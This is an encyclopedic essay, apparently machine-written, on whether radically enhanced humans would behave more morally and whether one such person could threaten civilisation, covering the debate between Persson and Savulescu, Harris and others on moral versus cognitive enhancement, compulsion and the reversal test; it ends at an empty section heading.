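# Whether enhanced humans would be more trustworthy, and whether one powerful person could threaten civilisation

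## The two questions and what they mean

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise people's abilities above the level that good health alone would give them. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists, philosophers and people who study catastrophic risk have argued about enhancement that would make people far more intelligent and capable than anyone now alive. They disagree about whether such people would be morally reliable, and whether one of them, acting alone, could wreck civilisation.

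Suppose a biologist of ordinary talent undergoes a treatment that makes her much more intelligent than any scientist in history. Her automated laboratory carries out her instructions, so she needs no staff. In a few months she can finish a project that would now take a government and thousands of employees several years, whether that project is curing a disease or creating a new one.

No private person has had that kind of power, largely because great destruction has required many people. Humans have long formed groups for tasks beyond any one member, which AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats as an existing case of intelligence above the individual human level. Building the atomic bomb took such a group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly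 enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, and that the United States had to set up the Manhattan Project to build one. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed ever to have had any. Bostrom then asks what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make a bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Enhancement could also let one person build such a weapon, by making the person more capable rather than the weapon easier to make.

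The first question is whether the biologist would behave better than people do now. The second is whether it would help if most people like her did, when a single exception may be enough to threaten civilisation.

Writers mean different things by wrecking civilisation. Bostrom defines it as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, worry most about what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks when a civilisation loses the ability to communicate across interstellar space. A plague could easily meet Bostrom's definition but not the other two, so an estimate of the danger under one definition does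 not apply directly to another.

### Enhancement and the routes to it

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, distinguishes therapy, which treats something diseased, injured or impaired, from enhancement, which improves a capacity that was already working. The distinction is sometimes unclear (some biologists regard ageing as a disease, for instance), but not for cases as extreme as the biologist's. Blackford also adopts the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate and radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement brings an ability close to the best that humans have achieved, while radical enhancement takes it far beyond that level, which Agar illustrates with Einstein's intellect and Usain Bolt's sprinting.

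Cognitive enhancement raises a person's intelligence, memory or speed of thought by technical means. Moral enhancement improves a person's motives or moral judgement by any means, including an ordinary good upbringing. It is usually called moral bioenhancement when the means are biomedical. What counts as an improvement depends on one's ethics, so *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) proposes a minimal test: the intervention must make someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in a given situation, without making them less likely to do so in other situations or towards other people. A drug that made people kinder to their friends but colder to strangers would fail this test.

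The singularity is a supposed period of very rapid technological change driven by greater-than-human intelligence. The computer scientist and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, expected such intelligence within thirty years. Two of the four routes he described involved enhancing humans. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent, or biology might improve the human intellect. Post-singularity humans are people altered by the technologies such a period makes possible.

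Some routes to cognitive enhancement are much further off than others. In 2024 the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, compared most of them against a deliberately extreme target, intelligence seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that by chance, so probably nobody alive has.

Drugs are the most familiar route but, so far, a weak one. Stimulants keep people alert, but a reader who commented on Benson-Tilsen's overview knew of no drug that does much more. Progress is difficult partly because, according to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, researchers first need a good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence.

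Genetic selection means choosing or assembling a genome, before a child develops, that contains many of the gene variants associated with high intelligence. In 2024, scores that predict IQ by adding up the small effects of many variants already explained over 12% of its variation. Benson-Tilsen calculates that very strong selection on such scores would, in theory, add about 50 IQ points. The main bottleneck at that time was that nobody fully understood how to put a cell with the chosen genome into the chemical state from which a healthy embryo grows. The child would then need some twenty years to grow up. Editing the genes of an adult brain would avoid the wait, but Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit on the gain was two or three standard deviations.

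Brain implants exist as medical devices, but their use to make healthy people much cleverer is speculative. Implants in 2024 made fewer than ten thousand connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they go in.

An upload is a person's mind run as software, which someone could in principle copy, speed up and edit. Uploading is the most speculative of the routes. Neuroscientists have some grasp of what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but according to Benson-Tilsen, they know little about the processes that take more than about five seconds, which thinking also depends on.

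People already rely on AI tools. Bostrom and Sandberg observed in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that computing had by then done more than biology to improve people's ability to process information. The essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes systems that work with people from systems that take over an intellectual task completely. This distinction matters for the first question because, if understanding more makes people behave better, someone who leaves all the thinking to a machine could gain the power without behaving any better.

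### Four parts of trustworthiness

Sotos's list of reasons why somebody might set off a civilisation-ending technology includes greed, hate, folly, gullibility, mental illness, ineptitude and equipment with no fail-safe. Only some of these are wickedness, so making people kinder would deal with only part of the list. It helps to divide trustworthiness into good motives, good judgement, the stability of both over time, and outside checks, because each can fail while the others hold.

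An extortionist who threatens a city has bad motives, but may also be clever, calm, consistent and right that the threat will work. More intelligence would make such a person more dangerous, unless it also changed what they wanted.

Judgement can fail in someone who means well. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the government bans research in nuclear physics to stop the secret from spreading, but someone publishes it anyway, perhaps believing that the benefits outweigh the risks. This person wants roughly what everyone else wants but is mistaken about the consequences. Persson and Savulescu are mainly concerned with malevolence, but they accept that incompetence and negligence may be as much of a problem. The philosopher Harris (2010) also separates judgement from motive in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, where he describes ethical expertise as being better at knowing the good and notes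 that people who know it still often fail to do it.

Stability means that good motives and good judgement last. Benson-Tilsen thinks value drift, a change in what a person cares about that the earlier person would not have endorsed, is much more likely through uploading than through the other routes. Much of what people value depends on deep brain structures, which are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. A kind and sensible person who became an upload might pass every test in the first week and care about something quite different a year later.

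Asking the upload would not settle the matter. Blackford argues that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judge the decision to enhance, so a person who had drifted a long way might sincerely report that all was well, or even that their judgment had improved. Some of these changes could be real moral progress, but outsiders may find it hard to tell progress from drift.

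Outside checks are everything beyond a person's own character that stops or discourages harm. The lives of hundreds of people can depend on a pilot, doctor or chef, as Persson and Savulescu point out, and the law and security measures discourage them from abusing that position. Needing other people's help is also a check, since assistants can refuse, delay or tell someone, but it is far from perfect. Many Manhattan Project scientists favoured international control of atomic energy after the war, but by Bostrom's account their views carried little weight.

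A missing check does harm only by letting through some other error, which may be very small. Even a decent, sensible and steady scientist can mishandle a container once, and if she works alone, nobody else is there to notice. Sotos cites a precedent for this general kind of catastrophe, a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s caused by an organism that a laboratory had preserved.

Checks also make it hard to predict how enhanced people would behave from how people behave now. Nearly everyone we have observed was living among others of roughly similar power, who could retaliate or stop cooperating. A comment collected on the wiki page *Human safety problem* offers the "pessimistic thought" that human friendliness is largely a tool for getting along with equals. If that is even partly right, some of what looks like good character is the effect of checks, and several of those checks no longer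 apply to the biologist with her self-running laboratory.

### Average reliability and the worst case

The two questions are linked because the total risk depends both on how many people hold a destructive power and on how likely each of them is to misuse it. While the risk is small, doubling the number of holders roughly doubles it, unless each holder also becomes half as likely to misuse the power. (Sotos builds a formula for the lifespan of civilisations on this relation.)

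Sotos counts someone as a holder only if they can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. For nuclear weapons he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Persson and Savulescu think that "perhaps millions" will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. If the number rose from two to two million, improvements in character would have to make each holder a million times less likely to misuse the power just to keep the risk the same.

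The risk also depends on how the unreliability is spread among the holders. If a million holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of using the power in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 63%. If instead 999,999 of them never would and one certainly will, disaster is certain, even though the average holder is exactly as reliable.

Suppose an enhancement makes people ten times less likely to misuse the power. In the evenly spread population, the yearly risk drops from 63% to about 10%. In the population with one determined person, it stays at 100% if that person declines the treatment or it doesn't work on them. Sotos likewise says that, in his model, an even spread is the best case for a given average, and a single capable actor who is certain to act ends the civilisation at once.

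Average reliability is how well the holders of a power behave on the whole, and the worst case is how the least reliable of them behaves. Most evidence about intelligence and conduct concerns averages. For example, a finding that cleverer people commit fewer crimes would be favourable evidence about the average enhanced person but rather weak evidence about the least reliable one.

The arithmetic assumes that the holders are independent of one another and that the first attempt succeeds, and these assumptions could be too pessimistic. Sotos allows that good defences would reduce the number of people who can actually end a civilisation. If more capable people built those defences, or caught would-be attackers in time, adding a trustworthy person to the group could lower the total risk.

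### The four positions

Persson and Savulescu hold that moral enhancement, by biomedical means as well as by education, is urgent, because even a tiny immoral minority with weapons of mass destruction could cause Ultimate Harm. (They do not ask anyone to halt cognitive enhancement in the meantime, since the research may need it.)

Harris and Benson-Tilsen expect more capable people to be safer. Harris thinks education and general cognitive enhancement are the reliable ways to improve conduct. Benson-Tilsen adds in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that wide access would make the moral majority better able to restrain those who deviate from it.

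Some writers on AI safety are more suspicious. They think nobody should trust a greatly enhanced person without checks, however decent that person used to be, because human decency has been shown to be reliable only in a narrow range of situations.

Bostrom and Sotos begin with how many people could cause mass destruction. Once it is easy enough, a few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them make catastrophe very likely, whatever everyone else is like, unless states become far better at stopping them. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it is an open question whether any technology will make destruction that easy, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that none will.

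## The case that moral improvement must come first

Persson and Savulescu first argued for urgent moral enhancement in a 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*. They summarised it in five claims, which Harris quotes in full. In slightly shorter form, they are:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than providing an equally great benefit.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or single individuals to harm millions of people.
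3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do that, a population as large as humanity's is bound to contain some of them, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible yet and probably won't be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and speeding it up makes this worse still, until someone finds effective means of moral enhancement and people apply them.

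The 2008 paper also contains the hypothesis that human morality evolved to suit small groups with simple tools. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Persson and Savulescu argue that education and social reform alone are unlikely to improve people's motives fast enough to avert disaster, so researchers should also look for biomedical means.

### Harming and helping

In 2007 a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in one morning. Persson and Savulescu wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly as he took them. Harris thinks this is plainly false. In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight with 290 people on board, overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb. Anyone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may save just as many.

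Persson and Savulescu reply that chances to save several people are rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but most will never be able to save that many. They accept that a typical person in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to effective aid agencies, but only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the agencies.

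It is hard to deny that people have more opportunities to kill than to save, but it doesn't follow that defenders will fail when an attack comes. Chances to save many lives are rare largely because threats to many lives are rare, and Schuringa got his chance when the other passengers needed it. For the survival of civilisation, the important comparison is between an attack and the defence against it.

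Smallpox is a better test. Harris points out that the disease killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century and that vaccination then ended it for good, so the number of lives saved keeps growing. Persson and Savulescu answer that the final eradication programme took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst-run ones. Someone who released a modified strain at every major airport could start a global epidemic far faster. Spreading the disease also takes less knowledge than preventing it, as English settlers showed when they did it with infected blankets. Even if everyone were immune to smallpox, an attacker could use another disease, such as Ebola.

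Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, trace these examples to a general fact about complex systems. A body stays alive only while many conditions hold, and removing any one of them can kill it, so there are many more ways to damage it than to improve it. (Societies are probably sturdier, because they can often replace what they lose.) Persson and Savulescu also argue that a killer takes away all the good in the victim's remaining life, while a rescuer can claim only part of the credit for the good in the life they save, because that good also depends on many other things. This difference may matter for praise and blame, but it doesn't make attacks more likely to succeed.

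The most convincing part of the asymmetry is that Ultimate Harm is permanent. Harris observes that if someone is about to set off a doomsday machine, a well-meaning person can save the world just as quickly by killing them first. Persson and Savulescu agree, but note that this rescue lasts only until the next threat, while Ultimate Harm lasts for ever, so defenders have to succeed every time. This argument would hold even if saving lives were as easy as taking them. It has much less force for a plague that kills 15% of humanity, from which the survivors could recover.

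### A morality for small groups

According to Persson and Savulescu, humans spent most of the past 150,000 years in small, close-knit societies whose tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Free-riders would have exploited anyone who helped every stranger, so evolution favoured concern for relatives, people one meets every day and the near future. Nor does sympathy grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, so a person who pities one sufferer doesn't feel a hundred times as much for a hundred. People also feel responsible for harm in proportion to how much of it they cause, so when many people kill the grass by taking a short cut across a lawn, each feels almost no responsibility.

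Most of this is plausible, but people seem to have become less violent without any biomedical help. Persson and Savulescu themselves quote Steven Pinker's estimate that if twentieth-century wars had had the death rates of a typical tribal society, they would have killed two billion people instead of 100 million. They respond that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could be catastrophic. They also suspect that hostility to outsiders has only become less visible, citing the massacres of the 1990s in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

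They think altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so treatment could in principle strengthen both. Their evidence includes similarities between identical twins and the claim that women are on average more altruistic than men. They even suggest making men in general more like women in empathy and aggression. But upbringing could explain some of the difference between the sexes, so that difference is weaker evidence than they think. A biological basis also doesn't guarantee a treatment, and they conceded in 2008 that treatment was then possible "only to a very small extent".

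A bigger problem is that the evolutionary account doesn't explain the worst case well. People with ordinary, narrow sympathies neglect distant strangers, but hardly any of them want to kill everybody, including their own families. The account fits climate change much better, because that harm comes from billions of people who each care slightly too little. Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of *Unfit for the Future*, focus on that problem and how liberal democracies could solve it. The one link they offer between evolved psychology and mass killing is that modern weapons work at a distance and so don't trigger the revulsion that blood does. That might make an ordinary officer or president readier to kill, but it does little to explain a person who sets out to end civilisation.

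### From dangerous science to cognitive enhancement

Persson and Savulescu think a single person could already make a biological weapon of mass destruction. They cite a group of Australian scientists who accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost all infected mice, and whose study then appeared on the internet. If cognitive enhancement speeds up science in general, it presumably speeds up discoveries like this one.

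In 2008 they compared the choice to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a small amount, which they said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. They argued that science will probably make an already high quality of life slightly higher, while slightly increasing the risk of death through its misuse. Almost anyone would refuse that lottery, so the argument depends heavily on whether the gains from science really are small.

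The ethicist Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that the gains from cognitive enhancement could be very large for the many people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Fenton also considers it risky to refuse enhancement, because humanity may need more capable scientists to deal with climate change in time. If so, concern for human survival doesn't automatically favour caution.

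Fenton's other objection is that moral bioenhancement depends on the science that Persson and Savulescu seem to want to slow. Nobody yet knows how to use drugs, surgery or genetic changes to make people more altruistic or just, and Persson and Savulescu had said themselves that finding out would take significant scientific advances. Continuing the research gives the immoral minority better weapons, but stopping it prevents the development of the treatment that is supposed to deal with that minority.

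In *The turn for ultimate harm*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) responded with a stronger claim about technology. They speculated that technological progress had been for the worse, all things considered, since around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means of Ultimate Harm, and that this would remain so until people could handle those means responsibly. But they still did not want research to stop. In their reply to Harris, they proposed using some of the science that cognitive enhancement would accelerate to find means of moral enhancement.

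Persson and Savulescu changed their emphasis between 2008 and 2017. According to Carter and Gordon, two philosophers who later criticised them, the 2008 paper had found sufficient reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". By 2017 Persson and Savulescu were saying that more than seven billion people could not have a decent standard of living without advanced technology, and that this technology even needed to be improved. They described their proposal as cautious, acknowledging that moral bioenhancement might not work, that people might misuse it, and that it would in any case need help from education and better institutions.

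The later position is that moral enhancement deserves a lot of effort now so that it arrives in time. This is easier to defend, but it makes "first" a claim about research priorities rather than the order of events. The biologist with the self-running laboratory could easily get her extra intelligence decades before anyone could improve her motives. Persson and Savulescu accept that the research will take time, "quite possibly too much time".

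### Whether the two kinds of enhancement come apart

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, deny that anyone can properly aim at cognitive enhancement without also aiming at some moral improvement, or the reverse. They start from the idea that cognitive enhancement aims at an intellectual life that goes well, and that this takes more than knowledge. They imagine a man called Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but he lacks wisdom. And most philosophers who write about wisdom hold that a wicked person cannot have it, so making someone wiser would also make them morally better. (Dennis Whitcomb, who reports this consensus, doesn't share it.)

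They also argue that being a good person involves emotions such as gratitude and compassion. Many philosophers think that emotions are judgements or at least contain them. Being angry with someone, for instance, involves believing that they have done wrong. On this view, a treatment that improved a person's moral emotions would also change how that person thinks.

The argument about wisdom relies on a very demanding idea of cognitive enhancement. A drug that improved memory, attention and technical reasoning would make a poisoner more dangerous even if it left him as foolish as Derek, and its makers would not have to care about wisdom. Carter and Gordon say explicitly that they are discussing aims and do not think cognitive enhancement is enough to produce moral enhancement. They show that the best kind of cognitive enhancement would be safer than Persson and Savulescu feared, but they show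 little about the kind that companies or governments would actually develop.

Their argument about emotions is stronger, and Persson and Savulescu largely accept it in their 2017 paper, where they say that moral reasoning and moral bioenhancement must work together. The hormone oxytocin, for example, seems to increase sympathy mainly towards a person's own group, so anyone who took it would still have to recognise that group membership is morally irrelevant. But they still deny that better reasoning is sufficient. People often know what is right and fail to do it, and they say neither reasoning nor cognitive therapy gives psychopaths more concern for others.

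Carter and Gordon advise dropping both labels and asking what each proposed enhancement would do. Would it lead people to treat each other better or worse, and in what circumstances? Would it increase the risk that someone will create or use destructive technology? These are good questions, but the answers will often depend on who gets the enhancement.

### Enhancing the researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), propose a policy based on who receives enhancement. Harris had objected that waiting for moral enhancement would mean losing lives that faster science could save. Gordon and Ragonese add, much as Fenton had, that waiting would delay moral enhancement itself. They know that Persson and Savulescu deny recommending a delay, but think the objection is fair against anyone who considers cognitive enhancement unacceptably risky without moral enhancement.

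Their proposal would introduce cognitive and moral enhancement in two stages, and both would be voluntary. At first, only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement would receive new forms of cognitive enhancement, under careful regulation. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, it would be available to everyone, but cognitive enhancement would be available only to people who had already volunteered for the moral kind.

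The obvious worry is that the first researchers would be enhanced cognitively but not morally. Gordon and Ragonese answer that a small, selected group is much less likely than the whole population to include someone who wants to destroy humanity, and that psychologists could screen the candidates. They accept that accidents or errors might let the enhancements leak to the public, but judge this risk smaller than the risk of never developing moral enhancement.

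This is a sensible way round Fenton's dilemma, and the small numbers in the first stage help. But the screening would have to be very good, because one failure could be much more serious among people with greatly increased abilities than among ordinary scientists. The second stage works only if governments can control access for a long time. A surgical implant might be fairly easy to control, but a pill that any competent chemist could copy would not be.

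The entry condition also does nothing about people who become dangerous without cognitive enhancement. If Persson and Savulescu are right that one person of present-day intelligence can make a biological weapon, that person has no need to apply for enhancement and so never has to meet the condition.

### Partial uptake and compulsion

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu expected that if a safe, effective moral treatment became available, the people who most needed it would be the least inclined to take it. They concluded that it should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water".

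Some invented numbers show why partial uptake is such a problem for them. If one person in ten million would destroy civilisation given the chance, there are about 800 such people in a world of eight billion. Suppose 99% of the population takes a treatment that never fails. If the refusals are random, about eight of the 800 remain untreated. If the would-be destroyers nearly all refuse, nearly all of the 800 remain, and the programme has achieved almost nothing against this particular danger. (It might still do a great deal for climate change, where a better average is what counts.)

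Harris turns this reasoning against its proponents. They want moral enhancement to extend to everybody but claim only that it would reduce malevolence, so some risk would remain even under a universal programme. They used the smallpox eradication campaign to show how hard it is to help people, since it had to cover every country on Earth. Compulsory moral enhancement would have to do the same, against the will of some governments.

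Vaccinators, however, did not need to treat everyone, because a virus dies out when too few people can catch it. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, suggests that immoral behaviour might respond similarly. Gibson cites researchers who argued that rudeness in organisations can spread to people who never met the person who started it. If enough people volunteered for moral enhancement, bad conduct might spread less and good conduct more, even among those who refused.

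This could help against violent movements that depend on recruits, but much less against someone who needs none. Gibson concedes that the police and counterterrorism agencies would still have to deal with determined individuals and small groups. Gibson also accepts that nobody knows what share of the population would have to volunteer, and that the share might be too high to reach without compulsion.

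By Gibson's account, the philosopher Vojin Rakić agrees that humanity may need moral bioenhancement to survive, but opposes making it compulsory. Rakić thinks compulsion would destroy a freedom so central to human life that the programme would itself be a form of Ultimate Harm. He would keep moral education compulsory and encourage people to choose bioenhancement, partly because he thinks more moral people tend to be happier, which would give people a selfish reason to volunteer. Gibson finds this incentive unconvincing, given how many people were already wary of a COVID-19 vaccine.

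Persson and Savulescu reply in two ways to the worry that moral treatment would reduce freedom. First, they argue that treated people would be as free as virtuous people are now. If freedom is compatible with our actions having causes, the treatment just adds a good cause. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, no treatment could fully determine them either. Second, they argue that some unchosen limits on what we can bring ourselves to do, such as the aversion to hurting other people, are good for us. Rakić answers that free will has a threshold and is not a matter of degree, so compulsory treatment would remove it rather than slightly reduce it.

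Neither of Persson and Savulescu's replies settles whether a state may treat people by force. A patient whose will is free after an operation can still have a serious complaint that they never agreed to it. Persson and Savulescu come closer to this problem in the 2017 paper, where they point out that every functioning society uses coercion, such as laws against killing and stealing, and that parents inevitably coerce their children. Gibson describes their later work as a retreat from compulsion, which is true of its tone, but they still do not rule out enhancement without consent, particularly for children, in whom they think it is likely to work best.

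Other writers have proposed narrower or less visible forms of compulsion. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* (2024) notes that some philosophers would force treatment only on psychopaths, whose antisocial behaviour may stem from abnormal empathy or emotional control. This would intrude on far fewer people, but it would miss anyone who wanted mass destruction for ideological reasons. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* cites Crutchfield, who would make enhancement compulsory and covert, so people presumably couldn't refuse it while it remained secret.

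Employers might get many people to take the treatment without forcing anyone. A commenter on Andersson's post *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* imagines police officers, doctors and teachers taking it because it helps them get jobs, until going without it starts to look suspicious. Another commenter replies that an employer might reward loyalty, and a government might reward ideological conformity, rather than concern for everyone's interests.

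Andersson's own objection is that morally flawed people would have to design and run the programme. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem and admit that they cannot eliminate it. They expect the early stages to be risky and the later ones safer, as the people in charge become morally better. This hope is reasonable for a voluntary programme, which people could leave if it went wrong. But in a compulsory programme, a government that chose the wrong traits would also change the people most likely to notice the mistake.

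## The case that more capable people would be safer people

Harris would avoid the bootstrapping problem by not choosing moral traits at all. He trusts education and general cognitive enhancement, which should let people see what is right more often without anyone deciding in advance which of their feelings to strengthen.

Harris's main example is racism. The philosopher Thomas Douglas had proposed that a treatment could make people morally better by weakening harmful emotions, including a strong aversion to particular racial groups. Harris doubts that such an aversion is much like a fear of spiders, because he thinks it usually rests on false beliefs about a group, which people often reach by generalising recklessly from a few cases. Education and clearer thinking can correct such beliefs.

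Persson and Savulescu cited research suggesting that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet. Harris replies that everyone does this but only a minority are virulently racist, so the tendency can't be very powerful. He adds that education, public disapproval and legislation have dramatically reduced racism over the past hundred years. This is decent evidence that people can improve without biomedical treatment, but only some of it is about reasoning, because legislation and disapproval work partly as external constraints, which a powerful enough person could ignore.

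Harris also doubts that any treatment could pick out the right emotions. Following the philosopher Peter Strawson, he argues that morality needs some strong aversions, such as the one we feel towards a person who has tortured somebody we love. In a public debate with Savulescu in Belgrade (Harris and Savulescu, 2015, *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*), Harris feared that a drug which made him rush to help a stranger in pain could make him less aware of people out of sight who needed help more. Caring about people we will never meet takes imagination and an ability to generalise, which is a reason to expect that better thinking would help.

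### Knowing what is right and doing it

Harris concedes the main difficulty, which is that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. He quotes George Bernard Shaw's definition of virtue as "insufficient temptation". He also thinks many failures have little to do with weakness, because people have many purposes besides being good, and these take up most of their attention.

Persson and Savulescu reply that it is unclear how cognitive enhancement could help people who, by assumption, already know what is right. For example, they say that no form of cognitive enhancement works as well as hormonal treatment that reduces the sex drive of paedophiles, and so the risk that they will abuse children. They also suggest that weak motivation may explain why morality has improved so little compared with technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates.

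In Belgrade, the questioner asked both men how to close the gap. Savulescu cited Ritalin, a drug for attention deficit disorder, which he said helps children control their impulses and do what they know is right. Harris agreed, but said the drug supported his own position because it also helps children concentrate and learn.

They may both be right. If someone fails to do the right thing because of distraction or impulse, a treatment for attention is both a cognitive and a moral enhancement, so the gap between the two is probably narrower than Persson and Savulescu suggest. But such treatments help least in the worst case, because anyone who spends years preparing to release a plague also needs patience and self-control.

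Harris has a better argument about mistakes. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its village idiots and that "just one could be too many". Moral treatment would do nothing about them, whereas Harris expects cognitive enhancement to reduce idiocy. That would deal with several of the reasons Sotos lists why someone might set off a catastrophe, such as folly, gullibility and ineptitude.

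Still, intelligent and well-meaning people can create serious dangers. Harris described in the debate how two research groups, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, had engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air because they realised it might mutate that way in nature. Savulescu thought that perhaps only people with a security clearance should see such methods. More intelligence might have helped the researchers foresee how others could misuse the method, or it might just have let them finish sooner.

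### The freedom to do wrong

Harris doesn't want to completely close the gap between knowing and doing. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that doing right is a choice only if we are also able to do wrong. He writes that "there is no virtue in doing what you must", so in his view a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would abolish virtue.

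In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas replies that Milton's line can mean two things. If it means that people are already moral enough, it is clearly false and conflicts with Harris's own remarks about temptation. If it means only that people have the capacity to be moral, it is no objection to a treatment that helps them use that capacity.

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* distinguishes freedom of choice from freedom of action. A treatment that restricted only someone's actions might leave all their immoral motives in place. It would not be moral enhancement by Douglas's definition, which requires better motives, but as long as it kept working, it would be just as good at preventing a catastrophe as a treatment that met the definition.

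Savulescu imagines an extreme version called the God Machine, a supercomputer built in 2045 that reads everyone's mind and silently changes the intention of anyone who decides to commit murder. He thinks the loss of freedom might be worth it, since most people never form such an intention and would live exactly as they do now. Harris calls this selling ourselves into slavery. He compares the machine to a censor, because people would never know how much it had interfered, and says they could not learn from moral mistakes it stopped them from making.

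Savulescu answers that some mistakes are now so catastrophic that no one will be able to learn from them. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, add that the machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restrictions. This is hard to answer if the machine works as described. Harris has a stronger objection when he doubts that anyone could trust a machine that powerful, or get it to give up its power.

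In the debate, Harris was less absolute about freedom than his use of Milton suggests. He accepted that there may be good reasons to make moral enhancement compulsory, as education is, if it were safe and effective. Yet in his earlier paper he wrote that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he might lack the courage to make that choice when the time came.

Someone who values freedom that highly can favour cognitive enhancement while expecting a few enhanced people to do terrible things. Harris gives reasons to expect that enhancement would improve conduct on average and strengthen defences against disease, asteroids and climate change. He gives much less reason to trust every enhanced person, and he says there is "no such thing as *ensuring* safety".

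### The reversal test

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen asks a narrower question, whether amplifying human intelligence would raise or lower existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, and AGI is AI that can do practically any intellectual work as well as people can. A favourable answer would settle only part of the question in this report, because a more intelligent population might become safer from AI and still be more exposed to home-made plagues. He also presents only the arguments in favour, leaving the opposing ones for possible later parts.

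His shortest argument is that making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it would probably lower the risk. He admits that this isn't really a proof.

The argument applies a method that Bostrom and Ord (2006) designed in *The Reversal Test* to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than the rest. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable kind.

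The reversal test is a check for bias in people who think that changing some quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. They consider changing the same quantity in the opposite direction. If they think that would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level can't be improved on. When a quantity can take many values, only a few of them are so good that a small change in either direction would make things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few. People who can't explain the coincidence should suspect that they are biased.

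There is sometimes good reason to think a trait is already near its best level. For example, evolution has probably brought the ratio of heart size to body size close to the best value. Bostrom and Ord think this argument fails for intelligence. Larger brains used to have drawbacks, such as needing more food, that matter much less today, and evolution selects for leaving descendants rather than for good lives.

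Opponents might say instead that the change itself would be too disruptive. To answer this, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison accidentally enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and that people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it would be good to let intelligence rise in that case, it would also be good to raise it in a world without the poison.

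This is a strong reply to anyone who feels that the present level is about right. It is weaker against someone who thinks a less intelligent humanity would have been safer, because that person doesn't believe both changes are bad. Persson and Savulescu come close to this view when they speculate that technological progress since about 1950 has been for the worse. Benson-Tilsen could answer that it is too late, since less intelligent people would still have nuclear weapons and would probably handle them worse. That would be a fair answer about weapons that already exist, but not about AGI or anything else not yet built.

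Bostrom and Ord also warn that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point than a narrow one. Benson-Tilsen's 2024 target of seven standard deviations above average would be such a change. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in a narrower range of circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. The test is also little help in judging the danger from one person far more capable than everybody else.

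### Whether good outcomes need more ideas

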